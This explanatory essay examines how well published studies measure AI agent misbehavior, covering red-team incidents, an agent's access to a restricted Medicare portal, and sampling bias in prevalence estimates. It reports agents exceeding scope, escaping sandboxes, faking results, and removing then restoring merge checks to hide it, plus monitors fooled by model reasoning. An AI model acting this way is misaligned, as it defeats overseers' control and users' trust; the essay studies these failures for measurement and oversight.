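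The number of cases depends on how people interpret them. In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude seemed to believe that its targets were part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were misaligned, because they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and pursued the task recklessly. Someone counting misalignment could have reported zero cases in July and three in September from the same transcripts.

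#### How often the dangerous conditions arise

The 82% figure comes from a simulation in which the only way to complete the task was to go outside its stated scope. Newer models did better, but Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably too high, because the AI auditor running the simulation tries to provoke misbehavior. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was fake.

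The rate of severe harm in deployment depends on how often customers' agents meet such conditions and on what they do then. Suppose that in deployment Mythos 5.1 caused severe harm in 33% of sessions with an impossible task and unclear limits, and never otherwise. Severe harm would then occur in about one session in 30,000 if one in 10,000 had these conditions, but in about one in 30 million if only one in 10 million did. Anthropic says it doesn't know how often these conditions arise in deployment, so the simulation can't show which rate is closer to the real one.

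METR's count of 44 incidents also lacks a denominator. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes these as cases where agents at major AI companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by faking results. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically.

### Anthropic's view of ordinary use

Anthropic thinks this behavior is unlikely in ordinary use because customers don't normally tell Claude to conduct a cyberattack, and because the company's products have safeguards that the tests lacked.

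Some evidence supports the second reason. Anthropic ran its safeguards on the transcripts of the first three incidents. The cybersecurity filters in Fable 5 would have blocked all three, partly because the instructions openly described an attack exercise. But the filters also flagged more than 40% of the models' turns when Anthropic gave them only the actions, so the instructions weren't the only sign of an attack. Auto mode, a safeguard in Claude Code that checks an agent's actions before they take effect, would have stopped two of the three incidents.

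This is better evidence about harm than about behavior, because a prevalence study of misaligned actions should include attempts that a filter stops. Customers who build their own agents may also have no equivalent of auto mode.

The first reason is harder to defend, because Anthropic's own simulations found related behavior in ordinary technical work. Anthropic gave models tasks in software engineering, data engineering and similar fields that they could complete only by probing or breaking out of a restricted environment. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic concludes that the behavior isn't unique to cybersecurity. Trying to leave a restricted environment is much less serious than attacking a stranger's database, but it suggests that a model can ignore a boundary without being told to attack anything.

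### The OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal

A real incident at OpenAI supports the same conclusion. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent bypassed an access restriction on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and opened non-public files.

The Australian health portal incident occurred in OpenAI's internal traffic, so a study of ChatGPT or Codex customers would not have included it. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that OpenAI was training its models to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) calls the system a research model. The reports use both "training" and "evaluation" for the exercise, but it was internal in either case. Some descriptions make it sound like a customer's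 request. For example, Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) cites Australia's prime minister as saying that the agent was researching public medical spending.

OpenAI noticed the access only in mid-August. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) relays the company's account that staff were then reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity because of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI notified the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after the access. The government's own systems had not detected the access. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

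The agent was apparently asked only to look up answers, a task a health economist could easily give a commercial agent. This weakens Anthropic's argument that ordinary users are safe because they don't ask for cyberattacks. However, the incident involved another company's model and may have happened without the safeguards of a finished product. One case also isn't enough to estimate how often agents that reach a locked page try to get around it.

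Both companies found these incidents in old records after the Hugging Face attack gave them a reason to look. A company that never searched its records would have counted no incidents. The number of publicly known incidents also depends on disclosure. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, OpenAI agents hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, and OpenAI chose not to disclose this until Reuters made it public. A rise in known incidents in the second half of 2026 may therefore partly reflect more searching and reporting.

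### Customer data that could test Anthropic's view

Testing Anthropic's view would require a random sample of whole agentic sessions from customers, including businesses and API users. Researchers would first estimate how often an agent can't finish its task within its permissions, or can't tell what it is allowed to access or change. They could then examine more sessions with either problem and count how often the agent crosses a boundary.

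Suppose 2,000 of a million sampled sessions contain such an obstacle, and the agent crosses a boundary in 20 of them. The rate is 1% when an agent meets an obstacle and 0.002% overall. Researchers would still need to sample sessions without an obvious obstacle, in case agents cross boundaries there too.

The records would have to include the results of the agent's actions and its permissions, since a database query that is routine for one agent can be an intrusion if another agent makes it. They would also have to include the actions that safeguards blocked, so that researchers could count failed attempts separately from successful intrusions.

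A judge would have to look beyond the agent's own account. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, the system flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the system to conclude that the environment was simulated. With the reasoning removed, the system flagged about 50%.

Anthropic can assemble records like these for some Claude Code users, but normally not for API customers or anyone with zero data retention.

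## How the missing traffic biases estimates for high-stakes agentic use

Nobody appears to have published a misbehavior rate from a random sample of businesses' agentic sessions. Anyone who wants such a rate has to infer it from studies of other traffic, and so needs to know whether those studies are likely to overestimate or underestimate it.

The table compares the main ones. It includes the full results of Stanford's part of the Anthropic pilot, from Shao, Zhao and colleagues' *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026).

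| Study | Traffic sampled | Traffic left out | Unit | What it measures | Agentic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, ChatGPT | 1.3 million conversations from users who share data | Enterprise, API, Codex, Temporary Chats, staff, attachments | Final reply | 20 kinds of misbehavior | Some tool use, no Codex |
| Williams and colleagues, Codex | 120,000 records of OpenAI staff | Customers, and staff work without the full code | Final turn | Misalignment | Yes, coding |
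| Sheahan and Carroll | 100,000 WildChat conversations | All private products | Final reply | 19 kinds of misbehavior | Very little |
| Sharma and colleagues | 1.5 million consumer Claude.ai conversations | Business and API use | Conversation | Potential to disempower users | No |
| Shao and colleagues | 249,834 consumer Claude.ai conversations | Team, Enterprise, API, Claude Code, Cowork | Conversation | Stakes and human control, not misbehavior | No |
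| Anthropic, API sample | 998,481 tool calls | Later steps of each job | Tool call | Risk and autonomy, not misbehavior | Yes |
| *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* | 8,600 sessions from volunteers and Transluce | Other companies' private code | Session | Overselling and monitor evasion | Yes, coding |
| *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* | 20,574 sessions in public repositories | Private code, and failures nobody objected to | Episode of misalignment | Failures that developers objected to | Yes, coding |
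| Aubakirova and colleagues | 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter | Local use, private servers | Token | Usage only | Inferred from indirect signs |
| Anthropic's search of test records | 481 million transcripts | Customer traffic | Transcript | Attacks on outside systems | Yes |

In every row, someone's consent or convenience determined what the researchers could study. None of the studies reports what share of all use its sample covers.

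The studies differ mainly in whether they cover many deployments or examine behavior closely. Anthropic's API sample and the OpenRouter data cover thousands of customers' products but give no misbehavior rate. The studies that judge whole agentic sessions do give one, but their sessions come from volunteers and people who work in AI. Researchers can't simply combine the two, because knowing how many AI agents are used in insurance doesn't show whether they misbehave at the same rate as the agents in volunteers' coding sessions.

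### The argument that published rates are too low

A simple argument says that published rates understate misbehavior in high-stakes agentic use. It has three premises:

- High-stakes agentic use is concentrated in traffic that the studies don't observe.
- Longer tasks give an agent more occasions to misbehave.
- Businesses don't supervise their agents well enough to make up for this.

Leaving out the missing traffic would barely bias the estimates if it were much like the observed traffic. The published rates could even be too high if businesses gave agents narrower tasks and checked their work carefully.

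### How much high-stakes work is missing

Models with access to high-stakes systems are clearly concentrated in the traffic that prevalence studies miss. The large studies of misbehavior in chat exclude coding agents, business plans and the API, so they cover few cases where a model can change a payroll database or place a trade.

The bias is weaker if "high-stakes" only means that a mistake would matter. Shao and colleagues sorted consumer Claude conversations by whether an error could be undone, who would see the result and how much damage it could do. Among conversations with a task to assess, 44% were consequential and another 12% were high-stakes, meaning an error would be irreversible or have a major public, financial or legal impact. For legal and financial guidance, the high-stakes share was about 24%. The sample runs from April 25 to May 9, after the US tax deadline, so the deadline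 doesn't explain these figures.

About a third of the conversations had no task to assess, so the high-stakes ones made up about 8% of the whole sample, which is still roughly 20,000 conversations.

People also handled high-stakes conversations more carefully. These conversations averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for trivial ones, and users took Claude's output without changes in 13% of them, compared with 21% of trivial ones. A false statement about a contract therefore usually does damage only if a person fails to catch it.

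This protection varies by task. The model did most of the work in 18.2% of all conversations, but in 42.9% of those about creating spreadsheets and 58.7% of those about creating presentations. Shao and colleagues think errors in such tasks are easy to catch. That seems optimistic for spreadsheets, where a wrong formula can go unnoticed for months.

Consumer chat also has emotional risks that most business agents don't share, such as the disempowerment that Sharma and colleagues studied. For example, an agent that matches invoices to purchase orders is unlikely to reinforce a user's delusions.

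Nobody can yet say whether consumer chat or the API has the larger share of high-stakes tasks. About 0.8% of the API tool calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible, but this can't be compared directly with 8% of conversations because one job can include many tool calls. If every job made 50 tool calls, for example, anywhere from 0.8% to 40% of jobs could contain an irreversible action.

What the observed traffic mostly lacks is therefore high-stakes *actions*. It contains plenty of high-stakes advice.

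### What longer tasks do to the rate

Suppose an agent has a 1-in-100,000 chance of doing something seriously wrong each time it acts, and that its actions are independent. The chance of at least one such failure in a job with *n* actions is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^*n*

If each action has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a serious failure, the chance of one is about 0.005% for a job with five actions and about 0.5%, or one in 200, for a job with 500. A company that ran 1,000 of the longer jobs a day would have a serious failure in about five of them, even though the rate per action seems negligible.

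If the failures cluster instead, for example because an agent misreads its instructions and then takes 100 bad actions in a row, they affect fewer jobs.

Long jobs may also raise the risk of each action. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often induce misalignment, and an agent that makes 500 calls will run into more of these failures than one that makes five. Anthropic also reports that Claude Code is working autonomously for longer.

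#### Narrower tasks

A business agent may do the same small job, such as matching invoices, thousands of times, and the company can test it on that job before relying on it. Its risk per action could be well below that of a general assistant.

The reduction in failures per action would have to be very large to offset the greater number of actions. If the invoice agent takes 500 actions and is five times safer per action than an assistant that takes five, about 0.1% of its jobs contain a failure, compared with 0.005% of the assistant's. To match the assistant's rate per job, it would have to be about 100 times safer per action. That may be achievable for a rigid task with few choices, but it seems unlikely for an agent that writes code or negotiates with suppliers.

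#### A rough test with coding sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* offers a partial test by comparing agents in code editors with agents on the command line, where developers tend to delegate larger jobs. The median command-line session has five user messages, compared with three in editors, and the longest 5% have at least 59, compared with 25 in editors.

The paper mostly gives each kind of failure as a share of all episodes. Converting those shares into episodes per 100 sessions gives approximately these figures:

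| Episodes per 100 sessions | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|
| All misalignment | 85 | 68 |
| Faulty code | 20 | 6 |
| Actions beyond the request | 10 | 5 |
| False reports about the agent's own work | 17 | 18 |
| Violations of the developer's instructions | 28 | 34 |
| Damage to external systems | 0.1 | 0.4 |

An episode can count in several rows. The last row is shaky because it rests on about 15 editor cases and 34 command-line cases, and the two groups used different agents for different tasks.

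The longer command-line sessions had fewer problems overall than the editor sessions, which is evidence against a simple link between length and misbehavior. But they had slightly more violations of instructions and about three times as much damage to external systems. Using the overall editor rate to predict the command-line rate would have overestimated total misbehavior but underestimated the most serious kind.

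The study counts only problems that developers objected to in the chat. Someone who delegates a large job and checks only the result may miss problems along the way, so the command-line figures could be too low.

Published overall rates based on older data may instead exaggerate how often newer agents fail, because misalignment per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Over the same period, false reports and violations of instructions grew as a share of the remaining problems.

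### Whether companies supervise their agents closely enough

The premise about supervision has the least evidence, because none of the studies compares agent misbehavior at companies that review their agents' work with agent misbehavior at companies that don't.

Some findings raise concerns about human oversight. In Anthropic's API sample, human involvement was less often visible in complex tasks than in simple ones. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, people made most of the decisions about what to do in a typical interactive Claude Code session, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction when the user knew the subject better, so the people best able to spot a bad step may be looking at fewer of the steps.

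The main counterargument is that companies have controls that hobby projects lack, such as code reviews, automated tests, limited permissions and approval rules for payments. These controls probably prevent a lot of harm, but they work only if the agent can't get around them.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a session in a project that required an approving review and a passing automated check before anyone could merge code into its main version. The agent told the user that the tests had passed and that it was merging. It then removed both requirements and merged the code, which triggered an automatic deployment. It restored the requirements immediately after the merge, so someone who looked at the settings later would have found both in place.

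A company could have prevented this by giving the agent an account that can't change the rules. But controls like these reduce harm more reliably than they reduce misbehavior. The agent might still have tried to change the rules, and a study of misbehavior should count the attempt.

Many kinds of work also have no equivalent of code review. If an agent answers customers' emails, each message may go out before a colleague reads it. A company can add an approval step, but an employee who has to approve 300 emails a day may soon stop reading them.

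The volunteers in the coding studies also watched their agents closely, so a company would need good controls just to match that attention. Some companies surely have such controls, but others run agents overnight with nobody watching.

### The likely direction for each type of behavior

The argument is convincing for some kinds of misbehavior and probably backward for others, so researchers shouldn't apply one correction to all published rates.

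Rates from ordinary chat almost certainly underestimate how often agents take unauthorized or destructive actions. A model that can't reach a database can't delete it, so its measured rate of doing so will be zero, however it would behave with access. Rates from public coding projects are a better guide, but they are probably also too low for agents that handle payments or medical records, since few of those projects involve such systems.

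The rates of check evasion found in public coding projects are probably too low for companies where most sessions involve a review. *Successful* evasion could still be less common at these companies than in public projects if the agent lacks the permissions to bypass the review.

The direction of the bias is harder to determine for false claims about finished work. ChatGPT's rate per reply probably understates the risk per job, because a long job contains many reports. But estimates from whole coding sessions could be too high or too low. Overselling was about six times as common in SWE-chat as in Transluce's own sessions, and an ordinary company could resemble either group. Editor and command-line sessions had almost the same rate of false reports.

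The direction of the bias is also unclear for lies about tools and invented facts. Agents use tools more, which gives them more opportunities to lie about the results, but software can check many of those results automatically. WildChat's much larger errors in agentic categories show that chat traffic is a poor guide here, but they don't show that the true rate in business use is higher.

Consumer rates of emotional harm, sexual content and help with self-harm are probably too high for most business agents, which rarely have such conversations. The exception is companion or therapy apps built on the API, whose users might have these conversations, possibly more often than ChatGPT's users do.

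Estimates of how often agents write faulty code could also be too high or too low. Company test suites may catch mistakes before an agent finishes, but old and undocumented company code may cause more of them.

So the argument mostly holds for harmful actions, which are the main reason to worry about agents. It doesn't establish how large the error is.

### How far the true rate could be from the published one

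Suppose researchers can observe 70% of an AI system's tasks and find serious misbehavior in 0.01% of them. The true rate is the observed part plus the missing part. The observed part contributes 0.7 × 0.01% = 0.007%, and the rest depends on the 30% of tasks that nobody saw:

- If the missing tasks have the same rate, the total is 0.007% + 0.3 × 0.01% = 0.01%.
- If they are ten times worse, it is 0.007% + 0.3 × 0.1% = 0.037%.
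- If they contain no misbehavior at all, it is 0.007%.
- If every one of them contains misbehavior, it is 0.007% + 30% = 30.007%.

The last two figures are bounds that require no assumption about the missing tasks. Apart from sampling error and mistakes by the judge, the true rate must lie between them, because a rate can't be below 0% or above 100%.

The upper bound shows that the data alone don't rule out a rate thousands of times higher than the published one. It is useless as a forecast, since nobody thinks an agent misbehaves in every task that researchers can't see. But researchers who rule out such a high rate are relying on a belief about the missing tasks, and they should state that belief so that others can challenge it.

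The bounds are 30 percentage points apart because 30% of tasks are missing. Gaining access to another 20% of all tasks would narrow the gap to 10 points, whatever researchers found in them, while judging ten times as many of the observed tasks wouldn't narrow it.

#### Adding an assumption

An upper limit on the misbehavior rate among the missing tasks makes the range much more useful. If those tasks misbehave at most 1% of the time, the overall rate can't exceed 0.307%. But a 1% limit may be too low, because a similar behavior, severe monitor evasion, occurred in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions. A limit of 1.9% would raise the maximum overall rate to 0.577%.

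Researchers can also start with the size of error that would concern them, calculate what rate in the missing tasks would produce it, and judge whether that rate is plausible. For the true rate to be 0.1%, ten times the published rate, the missing tasks would need a rate of 0.31%, or 31 times the observed rate. A difference that large seems implausible for bad grammar but quite plausible for unauthorized payments, if the observed tasks rarely gave the model access to a payment system.

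#### When the question is only about high-stakes tasks

A sample can cover a much smaller share of high-stakes tasks than of all tasks. Suppose the same sample covers 70% of all tasks but only 10% of high-stakes ones, and the observed rate in the high-stakes tasks it covers is also 0.01%. If the rate is ten times higher in the high-stakes tasks it misses, the true rate for high-stakes tasks is 0.1 × 0.01% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.091%, about nine times the observed rate. With no assumption about the missed tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.001% to 90.001%.

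A company could truthfully advertise 70% coverage in this situation. Someone deciding whether to let an agent handle pensions would need the 10% figure.

### What reweighting can and cannot fix

Reweighting corrects a sample that contains the right kinds of tasks in the wrong proportions. Researchers divide the tasks into groups, measure the rate in each group, and average the rates, weighting each by its group's share of the target population.

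Take 100,000 tasks, of which researchers can observe 70,000:

| Kind of task | Observed | Missing | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 63,000 | 0 | 0.005% |
| Coding | 7,000 | 20,000 | 0.055% |
| Making payments | 0 | 10,000 | Unknown |

The rate in the observed tasks is 0.01%, as before, because 90% of them are questions. But coding makes up 27% of all tasks and only 10% of the observed ones. If the missing coding tasks have the same rate as the observed coding tasks, the combined rate for questions and coding is 0.02%, twice the published figure.

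That is an improvement, but it assumes that the missing coding tasks resemble the observed ones. If the observed tasks come from hobby projects and the missing ones from banks, they may have little in common beyond the label "coding". Dividing coding tasks further, for example by permissions and length, would make the assumption more believable but leave some groups with very few observed tasks.

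Payments can't be reweighted because the sample contains no payment tasks from which to estimate a rate. A researcher could report 0.02% without disclosing that it excludes payments, or assign payments the coding rate, which would be a guess. It would be more accurate to report that the 90% of tasks with some data contribute 0.018 percentage points to the overall rate, and that the other 10% could add between 0 and 10 percentage points.

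The weighting that Dobi and colleagues use at Pinterest can't help either, because the payment tasks had no chance of being sampled.

Some kinds of use are also too new to appear in older samples. Williams and colleagues warn that their results aren't evidence that the forecasts would hold after a step-change in what models can do. Researchers can simulate new kinds of tasks, as Anthropic does when it tests agents. But Anthropic acknowledges that simulations never perfectly replicate real deployments and that a model may behave differently if it recognizes a test. Testing a simulated payment agent could show that a failure is possible, but not how often real customers create the conditions for it.

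### Remedies and the gaps they would close

Several measures could capture some of the missing traffic or show how much is missing. None closes every gap, and most would still rely on participants who choose to take part.

#### Separate rates for each product

Suppose a company samples 990,000 chats with a misbehavior rate of 0.01% and 10,000 agent sessions with a rate of 1%. The combined rate is about 0.02%, which looks reassuring even though agent sessions make up 1% of the sample and account for about half of the incidents. Reporting the two rates separately would show the higher rate in agent sessions.

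An AI company could report prevalence separately for chat, coding agents and opted-in API customers without much difficulty. Dobi and colleagues calculate rates for different parts of Pinterest and different countries from a single daily sample. OpenAI may already train on personal Codex sessions unless the user opts out, so it could begin with those.

Studies should report each rate with the share of the product's use that the sample covered, because readers need that share to calculate bounds on the rate across all use. Counting sessions is much less intrusive than reading them, so a company could often publish the share even if it has promised not to study some of the traffic.

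However, reporting separate rates would not fill in the missing traffic. The rates would still cover only users who share their data, and a company could choose to report only the products that look good.

#### A fixed judge inside customers' systems

A judge that runs inside customers' own systems and returns only counts could examine traffic under zero data retention and traffic from open-weight models on private servers.

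This arrangement makes the judge's mistakes harder to catch. Dobi and colleagues show that when a behavior occurs in 0.1% of cases, a judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of the remaining cases will produce about as many false alarms as real detections. Outside researchers who receive only a count couldn't tell the false alarms from the real detections. They could give each company test sessions with known answers to run, and ask its staff to check a random sample of the judge's decisions.

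Counts can also reveal confidential information. If a report covers 12 banks this month and 11 next month, the difference may expose the one that left. Differential privacy adds random noise so that including or removing one record barely changes the published result. *SHIP* (2026), a system for summarizing collections of text, releases its findings with differential privacy.

The noise needed depends on what the researchers want to hide. With a typical setting, hiding a single session might change a count of 240 by one or two. Hiding whether a company with up to 1,000 affected sessions took part would require about 1,000 times more noise, which would be much larger than the count itself. The method therefore protects individual sessions well but works poorly for small groups of large companies.

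Privacy researchers also disagree with Anthropic about how safe its existing summaries are. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes an attack in which someone plants conversations so that the published summaries reveal information about a particular user. It argues that Anthropic's outside privacy audit didn't rule this out, because the audit didn't consider attackers with links to the research groups. Anthropic considers the attack impractical because an attacker wouldn't know the question or the sampling dates in advance, and the planted conversations would have to be selected by random sampling.

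An attacker who plants sessions has far fewer ways to exploit a bare count than a written summary. But planted sessions could still distort a misbehavior rate, especially if the behavior is rare.

Companies would still choose whether to take part, and a rate measured among those that agreed would probably underestimate the rate among the rest. Requiring participation for access to the strongest models would reduce this problem, but the dispute over Fable showed that some customers would leave rather than take part.

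#### Outside auditors

Auditors can check whether a company chose flattering questions, dropped inconvenient results or missed some records. An auditor who had compared Anthropic's list of 141,006 test transcripts with its full records might have found the missing set.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes the pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR as resource-intensive and slow by an AI company's standards. The partnerships began in February, and the first results appeared in August. The groups couldn't refine their questions over many rounds on real data, the way Anthropic's staff do, because each round would have needed another privacy review.

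The agreements did protect the researchers' independence. Anthropic could review the work only for accuracy, user privacy, its own confidential information, and information that would help people break its rules. The groups could publish inconvenient findings.

However, Anthropic paid for the analysis and picked groups it already knew. Bringing in an auditor also doesn't give a company new rights over its customers' data. If a contract bars Anthropic from studying a bank's sessions, it presumably bars METR too unless the bank agrees. Companies that expect bad results may never invite an auditor.

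#### Public datasets of agentic work

Outside researchers need full sessions to test new definitions and replay tasks with new models. If AI companies also checked public datasets of these sessions against their private records, as Sheahan and Carroll propose, outsiders would know how far off the rates estimated from them are likely to be.

Privacy is the main obstacle. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which uses recorded coding sessions to build simulated developers, warns that such sessions can contain private code, credentials and identifying details. The simulations could also be used to imitate the real developers without their knowledge. The researchers asked participants for consent, deleted the uploaded sessions after the experiments and released none of them. This was responsible, but it means that no one else can use the data, even though participants consented to the study.

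New datasets may also overlap with old ones. SWE-Together, one of the public collections used in *SWE-WhatIf*, takes some of its sessions from SWE-chat. When two studies agree because they share volunteers, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Companies could share recordings of agents more safely if they made them in a copy of their systems filled with invented customers. The recordings would include realistic software and permissions, but employees might supervise the agent differently when no real money is at risk. People with the most confidential work would still be the least likely to contribute.

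#### Incident reporting

Reports of failures can cover traffic that no study does, because a victim can describe what happened even if the AI company kept no records. They are also the best chance of learning about failures too rare to appear in a sample.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its task and tried to conceal something, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent on the list effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence. This is only somewhat reassuring, because an agent that erased the evidence well would be unlikely to appear there.

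The number of reports may not rise and fall with the true rate. Dobi and colleagues found that confirmed user reports correlate only weakly with how common violating content is on Pinterest. Companies could make report counts more informative by also publishing the number of agent sessions in the same period, broken down by type of task and access.

Reports will come from people who noticed a failure and were willing to admit it. A legal duty to report could bring in companies that would prefer to stay quiet, but it wouldn't help with failures that nobody detects.
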